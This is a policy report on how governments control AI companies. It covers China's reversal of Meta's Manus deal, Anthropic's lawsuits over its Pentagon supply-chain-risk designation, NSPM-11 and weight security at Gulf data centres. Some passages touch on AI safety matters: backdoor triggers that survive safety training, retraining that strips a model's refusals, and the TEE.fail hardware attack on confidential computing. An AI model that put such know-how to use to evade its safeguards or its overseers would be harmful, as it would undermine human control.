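In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The US Treasury, which had just begun to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, raised questions about the investment. Semafor reports that Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards. American chip controls may also have contributed to the move. zhangxinyue (2025), in the Chinese business site TMTPost, cites reports that the company's head of research called US export restrictions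 a critical factor. Manus closed its Chinese operations and took its core staff with it. American security rules had therefore helped drive out a company that Chinese officials would later try to bring back.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. Fortune (2025) cited a report that the price was above $2 billion. Meta planned to put Manus's agents into its consumer and business products. On 8 January 2026, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said several departments would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

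In March, officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, banned the acquisition and told the parties to reverse it.

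### Why officials used investment review

Officials finally used an investment review, which was not on He Yadong's list in January. There was also a plausible case against Manus under export law. Caixin reported one lawyer's view that the company's software for planning and tool use might match China's list of restricted technologies, even though Manus had no large model of its own. If so, moving the code to Singapore could have required approval.

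But that breach, if there was one, happened in mid-2025, months before Meta bought the company. Officials could have punished Manus for the transfer under export and data law, but Meta would still have owned the company. The investment review rules, Zhou explains, allow officials to order the parties to return to their positions before the deal.

Investment review was difficult to apply because it covers foreign investment in China, and Meta was buying a Singapore business owned by a Cayman Islands company. The order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a legal entity. O'Melveny reads this as a sign that officials looked past the corporate structure to the Chinese business underneath. Zhou calls this principle substance over form. The technology, founders and engineers all came from China, so a new headquarters did not change what Meta was buying.

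The wording may be less deliberate than that, since Chinese planning officials routinely call an investment under review a "project." It was still convenient, because an order naming a company would have required officials to choose among the Beijing company of 2022, the Singapore subsidiary and the Cayman parent. If they had chosen the Beijing company, Meta could have argued that it was no longer part of the deal.

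The government's public justification has been general. In January the commerce ministry said that companies that invest abroad, export technology, send data across borders or carry out mergers must obey Chinese law and complete the required procedures, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). State media were blunter, accusing Manus of going abroad to "bathe", meaning to wash off its Chinese identity and escape regulation, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

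RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Manus as an AI capability of Chinese origin and argues that Beijing wants to keep such talent and technology at home for self-reliance, even as it encourages companies to expand overseas. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials also worried about user data linked to China and about strengthening an American competitor. Both explanations are informed guesses, because officials gave no reasons in the order.

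The ministry's appeal to procedure is weaker because companies cannot learn from the order which step Manus missed or what harm the sale would have done. Defenders can reply, with some justification, that the filing rules were already in force and that Meta and Manus could have asked before closing the sale. But Manus had shut its Chinese offices, so it had some reason to think the rules no longer applied to it.

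### Undoing the sale

Siew (2026) pointed out in *Blocked Manus deal* that by the time of the order, the investors in Manus already had their money and some of its staff were reportedly working for Meta. Meta had owned the company for four months. In that time engineers can copy source code into shared storage, connect the two companies' customer records and explain their designs to new colleagues. A company can delete the files later, but its staff will remember what they learned, and an outsider can hardly verify that no copy survives.

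Meta did not contest the order, and by 29 April it was reportedly prepared to reverse the purchase. The separation took months. Meta barred Manus and its employees from its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta also told staff to phase out Manus, and that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

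Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reports, citing people close to Manus, that earlier shareholders Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm) eventually bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion. The investors had already taken their profit from the sale to Meta, so they had to raise new funds to reverse it.

Separating the user data was more disruptive. Manus told certain customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, the day of Meta's purchase. They had until 23 August to make a backup, lost access for two days, and could then load the backup into the separated service. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions" but did not name them. Stanciuc treats it as a harm caused by Beijing's decision. Because the deletion affected only some users, privacy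 laws in their countries may also have contributed.

Manus resumed independent operations under its original founders at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus's parent announced more than $500 million in new investment on 8 October, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The investment valued the company at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. AsiaOne adds that Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could help it prepare for a share listing in Hong Kong, though not before 2027.

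Manus's staff are now spread over several countries. On the day of the funding announcement, the company advertised 17 kinds of job, all in Beijing. It still has more than 100 employees in Singapore, according to Lianhe Zaobao's 3 December column *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), and remains active in Japan and San Francisco.

Manus clearly has a working copy of its code, because it released a new version on 28 September, but no public document shows whether Meta kept a copy or how many Manus engineers stayed at Meta. The barrier Meta put up in June kept Manus staff out of Meta's data, but it did not remove any Manus code that Meta may have copied in the previous five months. Beijing got the company out of American ownership, but only Meta could show whether it still has the know-how.

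A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that all sides had gained: Meta got its money back, Chinese regulators stopped the sale, and Chinese investors now own most of a company with fresh capital. Someone who helped arrange the outcome has reason to describe it favorably, and the account leaves out the months the founders spent unable to leave China.

### The founders' exit bans

A government agency publicly issued the 27 April order, and Manus published its own notice to users. The evidence for the exit bans is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources in newspaper reports. The Financial Times reported that officials imposed the bans while investigating whether the sale had broken investment rules.

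The same newspaper reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders, and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators still had to give final approval to the plan for reversing the sale. now財經's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, which cites the same report, adds that regulators had assured Manus that its business would not suffer once it separated from Meta.

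Anonymous sources told Lianhe Zaobao that the bans on both men had ended by October. Xiao was in Singapore when Manus released its new version on 28 September, but the sources' account is the only evidence that Ji's ban had ended.

The timing suggests that officials used the bans to get the sale reversed. They detained nobody, but they barred the two people whose cooperation was most needed for the separation from leaving China until the shares had changed hands. The bans may instead have been routine. Chinese authorities often stop people from leaving during an investigation, and the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets central government departments block a citizen's departure if it might harm national security.

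Meta may have needed little persuading anyway. It earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, roughly a tenth of its revenue, so it had good reason not to fight Beijing over a $2 billion purchase. The bans probably put more pressure on the founders, who might otherwise have stayed in Singapore and kept working for Meta.

### Travel limits at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other firms

Xiao and Ji were under investigation, but other reported limits apply to AI staff who are not accused of anything. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential work, and that Washington might have one arrested as a bargaining chip, as Beijing believes it did in 2018, when Canada detained the Huawei executive Meng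 Wanzhou at American request. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for its open-weight models, had a stricter arrangement. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding some employees' passports. These employees mainly worked on developing models, and they were reportedly told it was because they might know trade secrets or even state secrets. Holding the passports let the employer enforce the travel limit without involving border police.

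Many Chinese state employees have to hand in their passports and ask permission for private trips, but this is less common at private start-ups. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully. High-Flyer would need a legal basis or the employees' consent to hold their passports, and consent means little if employees could lose their jobs for refusing.

Press reports in May 2026 described a wider rule requiring AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. The government has not published such a rule and is not known to have confirmed it, so outsiders cannot check which posts it covers, which agency decides, or whether a refused employee can appeal. Coverage probably depends on what officials and employers think a person knows, as it reportedly did at DeepSeek. The State Secrets Law has a clearer test,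 whether a person holds a classified post, but most staff at commercial labs do not hold one.

The separate reports over 15 months make it likely that some travel limits exist. They are much weaker evidence of how widespread the limits are, because they do not establish how many people have asked to travel or how often officials refused. Any count of refusals would also miss a researcher who never applies because a manager has hinted that the answer would be no.

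Beijing's reported concern about leaks seems reasonable. American labs also restrict what their staff may disclose, and a researcher at a foreign conference is an obvious target for recruiters and intelligence officers. But travel limits also keep researchers from learning what others are doing, and they may make Chinese scientists abroad reluctant to take a job at home if they cannot be sure of being allowed to leave again.

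### Whether moving abroad still frees a company

The measures depend on different ties to China, and a move abroad does not weaken them equally.

| Measure | Tie it relies on | Effect of moving abroad | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to reverse the Manus sale | Chinese origin of the technology, team and business | Did not prevent the order | Official announcement, without reasons |
| Exit bans on Xiao and Ji | Presence in China | Protects a person who stays away | Unnamed sources |
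| Passport custody at DeepSeek | Employment in China | Little use to staff who cannot leave to begin with | Unnamed sources |
| Approval rule for AI staff | Work at a Chinese company | Unclear for staff already posted abroad | Press reports; no published text |

Xiao and Ji had moved to Singapore with the company, and China could impose exit bans on them only because they went to Beijing when officials summoned them. If they had refused, Chinese officials could still have pressured their relatives or business partners, but could not have stopped the two men at Singapore's airport.

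O'Melveny and Zhou both conclude that a company whose technology and people came from China cannot reliably escape China's claims over it by moving its headquarters. But Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI quoted by Semafor, thinks Manus handled its move badly. Shao says many Chinese companies have built up real operations in Singapore as a long-term strategy, whereas Manus left abruptly and late. zhangxinyue reports that Manus registered a Singapore entity in August 2023 but moved its headquarters and core staff only in 2025.

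The Manus case alone cannot settle this disagreement. Settling it would require a Chinese-founded company that left China early, developed its main technology abroad and then sold itself to an American buyer. If Beijing did not intervene in that sale, Shao's explanation would be the better one.

Manus also kept much of what it had gained by moving. Its overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, it stores its data there and in the United States, and its main product is for customers outside China. Beijing prevented a sale to an American technology company but did not force Manus to return to China, although the new owners and the hiring in Beijing strengthen its ties to the country. The common claim that moving abroad no longer frees a company is therefore too broad. A move can still help a company reach foreign customers and investors, but it may not leave the founders free to sell to whomever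 they like.

China also blocked the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of Swiss company ABB's robotics business in late 2026 because the purchase included operations in China, according to the December column in Lianhe Zaobao. Those operations were a more conventional tie to China than Manus had. SoftBank and ABB are considering a deal that leaves them out. Manus had no equivalent remedy, because it had already closed its Chinese offices and could not change where its engineers had written the software.

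Beijing could enforce its claim on Manus only because it had leverage over nearly everyone involved. The founders were in China, the investors who bought the shares back do much of their business there, and Meta had Chinese advertising revenue to lose. A start-up might ignore the same one-sentence order if its Chinese founders had become citizens elsewhere, its investors were American, and its buyer had no business in China.

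## Contracts and disputes between labs and governments

Governments can also buy access to a lab's models. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 under terms that limited how it could use the model. In early 2026 the two sides began a dispute over those limits. Their lawsuits revealed much more about what the government had obtained and what it still wanted than contract announcements usually do.

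### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and based largely on undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

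In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

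The Pentagon objected to a private company adding limits to those already in law. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be accurate. A supplier that can grant exceptions to a ban has a say in those cases, and a commander could reasonably object to that even if no call was ever needed.

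On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement on a new contract.

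### The two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the technology |
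| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

At a hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and that its software might contain restrictions the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government also argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future version of Claude, and that judges should defer to the military's assessment of that risk. Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for an advocacy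 group close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

The worry about hidden restrictions has some technical basis. Nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its weights, and Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a planted trigger can survive safety training. But both problems apply to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

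Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress wrote section 4713 to deal with covert sabotage by hostile actors, such as suppliers with ties to Russian or Chinese intelligence. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The statute usually requires notice and 30 days to respond, and Anthropic objected that Hegseth had bypassed this by declaring an emergency while keeping Claude in use for up to six months. The statute also allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Anthropic argued that he could have ended the contract instead. Finally, the company argued that he had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements.

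Lin agreed with nearly all of this in the parallel case under section 3252. The government gave its reasoning in a single four-page memo, written after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government also admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

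The Washington court reached the opposite result. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the free-speech claim, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms.

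The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict. Section 4713 uses "any person" and "manipulate", which are broader than "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252, so a company could fall under section 4713 but not section 3252. The wording does not explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, because both were judging the same officials' reasons for the same decision.

The statute's wording permits the majority's reading, but that reading would turn many ordinary software licences into security risks. The main complaint in Frazier (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, is that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Judges may still be reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon in wartime. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation after weighing one company's financial losses against judicial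 interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

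The section 4713 designation remains in effect for now. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors.

### What refusing cost, and what OpenAI accepted

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, and Lin's order of 26 March prevented much of the loss. But customers can react more strongly than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to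 Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

News reports cited by Lin indicate that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after the designation. Former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation was a pretext for punishing Anthropic after talks failed, according to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026). The government's continued use of Anthropic's models supports that view, though officials could answer that an exceptional cyber model was worth some risk.

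OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, and they refer to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

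If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon therefore seems to have cared more about who formally sets the limits than about which supplier could interfere. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives the Pentagon rights that offset OpenAI's technical control.

### NSPM-11 and control of a deployed copy

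On 5 June, while both lawsuits were pending, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It extends the Pentagon's main demand to the intelligence agencies and other national-security users. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

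Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. This route is legally safer for the government than the one Hegseth took, because it does not require calling a company a potential saboteur, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. However, the memorandum does not define a pattern of resistance, so a lab cannot know how many refusals would lead agencies to end its contracts.

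The memorandum also told agencies to set up partnerships within 120 days to help "willing" companies protect their most advanced technology. The help may include intelligence about threats, joint security exercises, personnel vetting and better protection for data centres. A lab that fears Chinese espionage has good reason to want this, and in return officials would learn a great deal about how it guards its weights. The memorandum does not expressly exclude companies that lose contracts, but agencies can decide whom to help.

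The effect on a lab's control depends on where the model runs. A lab that hosts the model can cut off the customer even if a contract forbids it. If agencies apply the memorandum strictly, they will therefore prefer to run copies of the model on machines that they or their contractors control.

Once Anthropic delivered a Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it could not access the model, change it, shut it down or see what users asked. The ban on surveillance and autonomous killing was only a promise in a contract. If a military unit had broken it, Anthropic could not have stopped the model and might never have found out.

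But a state that has a copy of a model is still limited by the refusals trained into it, and the copy does not improve on its own. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train and supply a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test. When new models appear every few months, a lab's strongest leverage over a military customer may be its ability to withhold the next one. An agency that can read and modify the weights could retrain the model itself, and researchers have shown that fairly modest retraining can remove many refusals. But it is unclear from the public court papers whether the Pentagon or its contractors could do this with Claude.

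The right to modify a model or move it to another contractor depends on the licence as well as possession. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on acquiring such intellectual property rights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that the department was in a dispute with Anthropic within five months, and argues that this exposed a conflicted strategy.

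### Britain, France and Canada

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, neither of which is legally binding. They cover investment, cooperation on security and the use of AI in public services. OpenAI's also provides for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. None of these agreements provides for giving the government a copy of a model's weights.

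The institute's testing gives the state deeper access. The institute and its American counterpart examined a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 both companies said they had given the two institutes versions of models with some safeguards removed, as well as unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points much faster than an ordinary user can. The state thus gets access to hosted models and some research knowledge, but the labs have not reported handing over the weights of their closed models.

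The government set up the institute without legal power to demand access to a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading labs had not let it test models before release, despite their promises at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit five months earlier. No public penalty followed. Access has improved since then, probably because the institute's technical staff are useful to the labs. But a lab that stopped cooperating would lose a capable tester and some goodwill, whereas Anthropic's refusal in Washington put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

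In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris lab that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement gives the military, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement. The models are to run on infrastructure under French control, and the ministry can have them adapted to its own data.

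That description suggests that copies of the weights run on machines outside Mistral's control, but a French cloud company or Mistral itself could operate the servers. The ministry has not published the contract, so it is unclear whether Mistral kept any limits on military use. Possession hardly matters for Mistral's open-weight models, since the ministry could download them without any agreement. It would still need Mistral for closed models, adaptation and support.

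Canada's agreement with Cohere, a Toronto lab that sells models to businesses and governments, is less specific. In a memorandum announced in August 2025, the two sides agreed to look for ways to use Cohere's technology in the public service and build up Canada's AI industry. Ottawa had already committed up to C$240 million towards computing capacity for the company. The announcement did not mention early testing, transfer of weights or access to unpublished research. Cohere often installs models on a customer's own machines, so a later contract could give a government department its own copy. The company has also published the weights of several models for non-commercial use, so a government can download them but does not have the right to use them for every purpose.

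| Host and lab | Hosted model | Weights | Unpublished research | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Anthropic | Yes, for civilian agencies | Copies on defence systems | Not as part of the supply contract, so far as is known | Court papers; parts of the terms |
| Britain, several labs | Yes, including some unreleased models | None reported | Some details of safeguards | Memoranda; some test results |
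| France, Mistral | Possible | Probable for defence use | Unknown | Official announcement |
| Canada, Cohere | Possible | Possible under a later contract | None announced | Official announcement |

The table cannot show which government has the most influence. France may have accepted strict limits in return for its copies, and British officials may learn a lot in private conversations that no memorandum mentions.

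### Data centres in the Gulf

Gulf governments provide land, power and money for data centres, but they need American permission for the most advanced chips. Much of what a Gulf state can obtain from an American lab therefore depends on conditions the US government sets.

In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, under an assurance agreement that the American and Emirati governments helped to develop. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. That December, Axios reported that Washington had approved the export of chips to a site that Microsoft operated in the Emirates. The export licence also restricted who could enter the site. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under an American arms embargo and anyone who worked for the Chinese government or for an organisation with headquarters in China.

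The next projects are much larger. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42 and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish.

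Weight storage is the hardest condition to design, because ordinary encryption protects the file on disk but not while the model is running. In 2024 Microsoft executives told Reuters that they were considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area with restricted access for the chips and the weights. Newer processors also support confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the model while it runs and the lab releases the decryption key only after verifying that the machine is running approved software. Someone who cut the power and took the server would have only the encrypted file.

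These protections are weaker against someone who controls the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge the proof that a machine was secure, which also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. They did this in a laboratory. At a working site, guards or cameras might catch anyone who tried it, though a host government could replace the guards.

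Suppose that Tamarack, the imaginary Californian lab, runs its newest model in its Gulf data centre, and the local government wants a copy. Officials could order the operator to let them in, or pressure local technicians. They could also cut off the electricity until Tamarack agreed to some other demand, which would interrupt service to its customers but would not give officials the weights. The United States could respond by stopping further exports of chips, spare parts and software. The threat of this would be most effective while the campus was still under construction, and weaker once the host had most of the machines it wanted.

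The likelihood of any of this depends on licence and contract terms that outsiders cannot read. American law generally keeps licence applications and their details confidential, and the companies have released only summaries of their contracts. The announcements for Stargate UAE did not specify whether OpenAI would store the weights of its newest models there, who would hold the keys, or what its staff should do if the local government ordered them to open the servers.

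## Foreign staff, security clearances and vetting inside the labs

Departing staff take research knowledge with them, so governments try to influence who a lab allows near its most sensitive work, mainly through security clearances, export licences and visas. Many of those affected are foreign researchers, but nobody outside the labs knows how many.

### What the workforce figures measure

The 70 percent estimate for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies for signs that each person was born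 or educated abroad. Fifty appeared to come from China and 14 from India.

CSET recorded the researchers' jobs as of September 2022, though people often date the figure to July 2023. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities while they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired. The study therefore describes senior academics much better than it does the staff of a frontier lab in 2026.

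*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, found that China produced 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019. MacroPolo studied people who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and assigned them to countries by their undergraduate degrees, so someone who left China at 22 and became an American citizen still counts as Chinese. The percentages cover researchers worldwide, not only those who work in the United States.

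The claim that 72 percent of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at American institutions is unreliable, though Just Security and a July policy brief by NSPC Batten (2026) both repeat it. The number appears on a page titled *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, which is dated June 2020 but describes papers from 2024. Another page on the same site, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, reports that only 11 percent of top Chinese-educated researchers remain in China and that the share is falling. Version 2.0 of the tracker found the opposite trend, with more Chinese researchers taking jobs in Chinese industry.

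Figures for individual companies cover only part of their staff. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence lab were all immigrants, seven of them born in China, but that was one team of prominent recruits. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) counts 219 people approved for H-1B visas, temporary visas for skilled workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The count excludes staff on other visas and may include people who have since left. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* cites a 2019 finding that 66 percent of 50 promising AI start-ups had an immigrant founder, but this does not cover their employees. Only a lab's own personnel records could show how many of its staff the deemed-export rule affects.

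### How Americans and their employers get clearances

Only US citizens, including naturalised ones, can get an ordinary US security clearance. A government agency or cleared employer must sponsor the applicant for a particular job. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. Officials then assess the applicant against 13 guidelines, including ones on foreign influence and financial trouble, and continue to run checks after granting the clearance.

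A naturalised American with parents in China can still get a security clearance, but officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a clearance decision, and courts have generally stayed out of such decisions since. An agency can therefore remove a lab employee from classified work with little risk that a judge will reverse the decision.

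After a sponsor requests clearance for a company site, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the company's ownership and management. The company signs a security agreement. Its senior executive, board chair, security officer and insider-threat official usually need clearances at the same level as the site. Other directors can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified matters, so a foreign citizen can stay on the board. If the company will store classified material, it also needs approved rooms and computer networks.

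For the FOCI review, the company completes a form that asks whether foreigners own 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, whether non-citizens serve as directors or executives, and whether it has foreign debts or earns much of its revenue abroad. If any answer is yes, officials assess the risk and, if necessary, require a remedy such as a security control agreement. The company must also report any later changes, so a facility clearance gives Washington some influence over a lab's future fundraising. For example, if Tamarack, the imaginary Californian lab, gave its Gulf investor a second board seat, officials could suspend its clearance until it agreed to new safeguards.

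The form does not ask about ordinary employees, so a lab can hold a facility clearance while many foreign researchers work elsewhere in the company. In practice, the whole research staff may help train a model in ordinary offices, and a smaller cleared team then adapts it for government users and supports it on classified networks. The cleared team cannot tell uncleared colleagues what those users asked or describe classified failures. If Tamarack's model failed on a military network, the person who designed its training might never learn why. A lab that wants a lot of defence work therefore has some reason to prefer American citizens even for jobs that do not yet require a clearance.

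### British and Israeli vetting

In Britain, too, people need a sponsor for a clearance. The levels most relevant to a lab are the counter-terrorist check, the security check and developed vetting, which is the most intrusive. Because officials rely heavily on British records, applicants normally need to have lived in the United Kingdom for about three years for the first, five for the second and ten for the third, though sponsors can sometimes make exceptions. Clearance does not generally require British citizenship, but some defence and intelligence posts do.

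A Chinese citizen who has lived in London for six years could therefore, in principle, pass a British security check, while an American who arrived last year might not meet the residence requirement. In California, the reverse is true. Meeting the residence requirement does not guarantee a British clearance, because vetting officers also consider family ties and loyalties abroad.

A British company that holds material classified as secret or above on its own premises needs a separate facility clearance. As in the United States, the company needs a government sponsor, and officials examine its foreign ownership.

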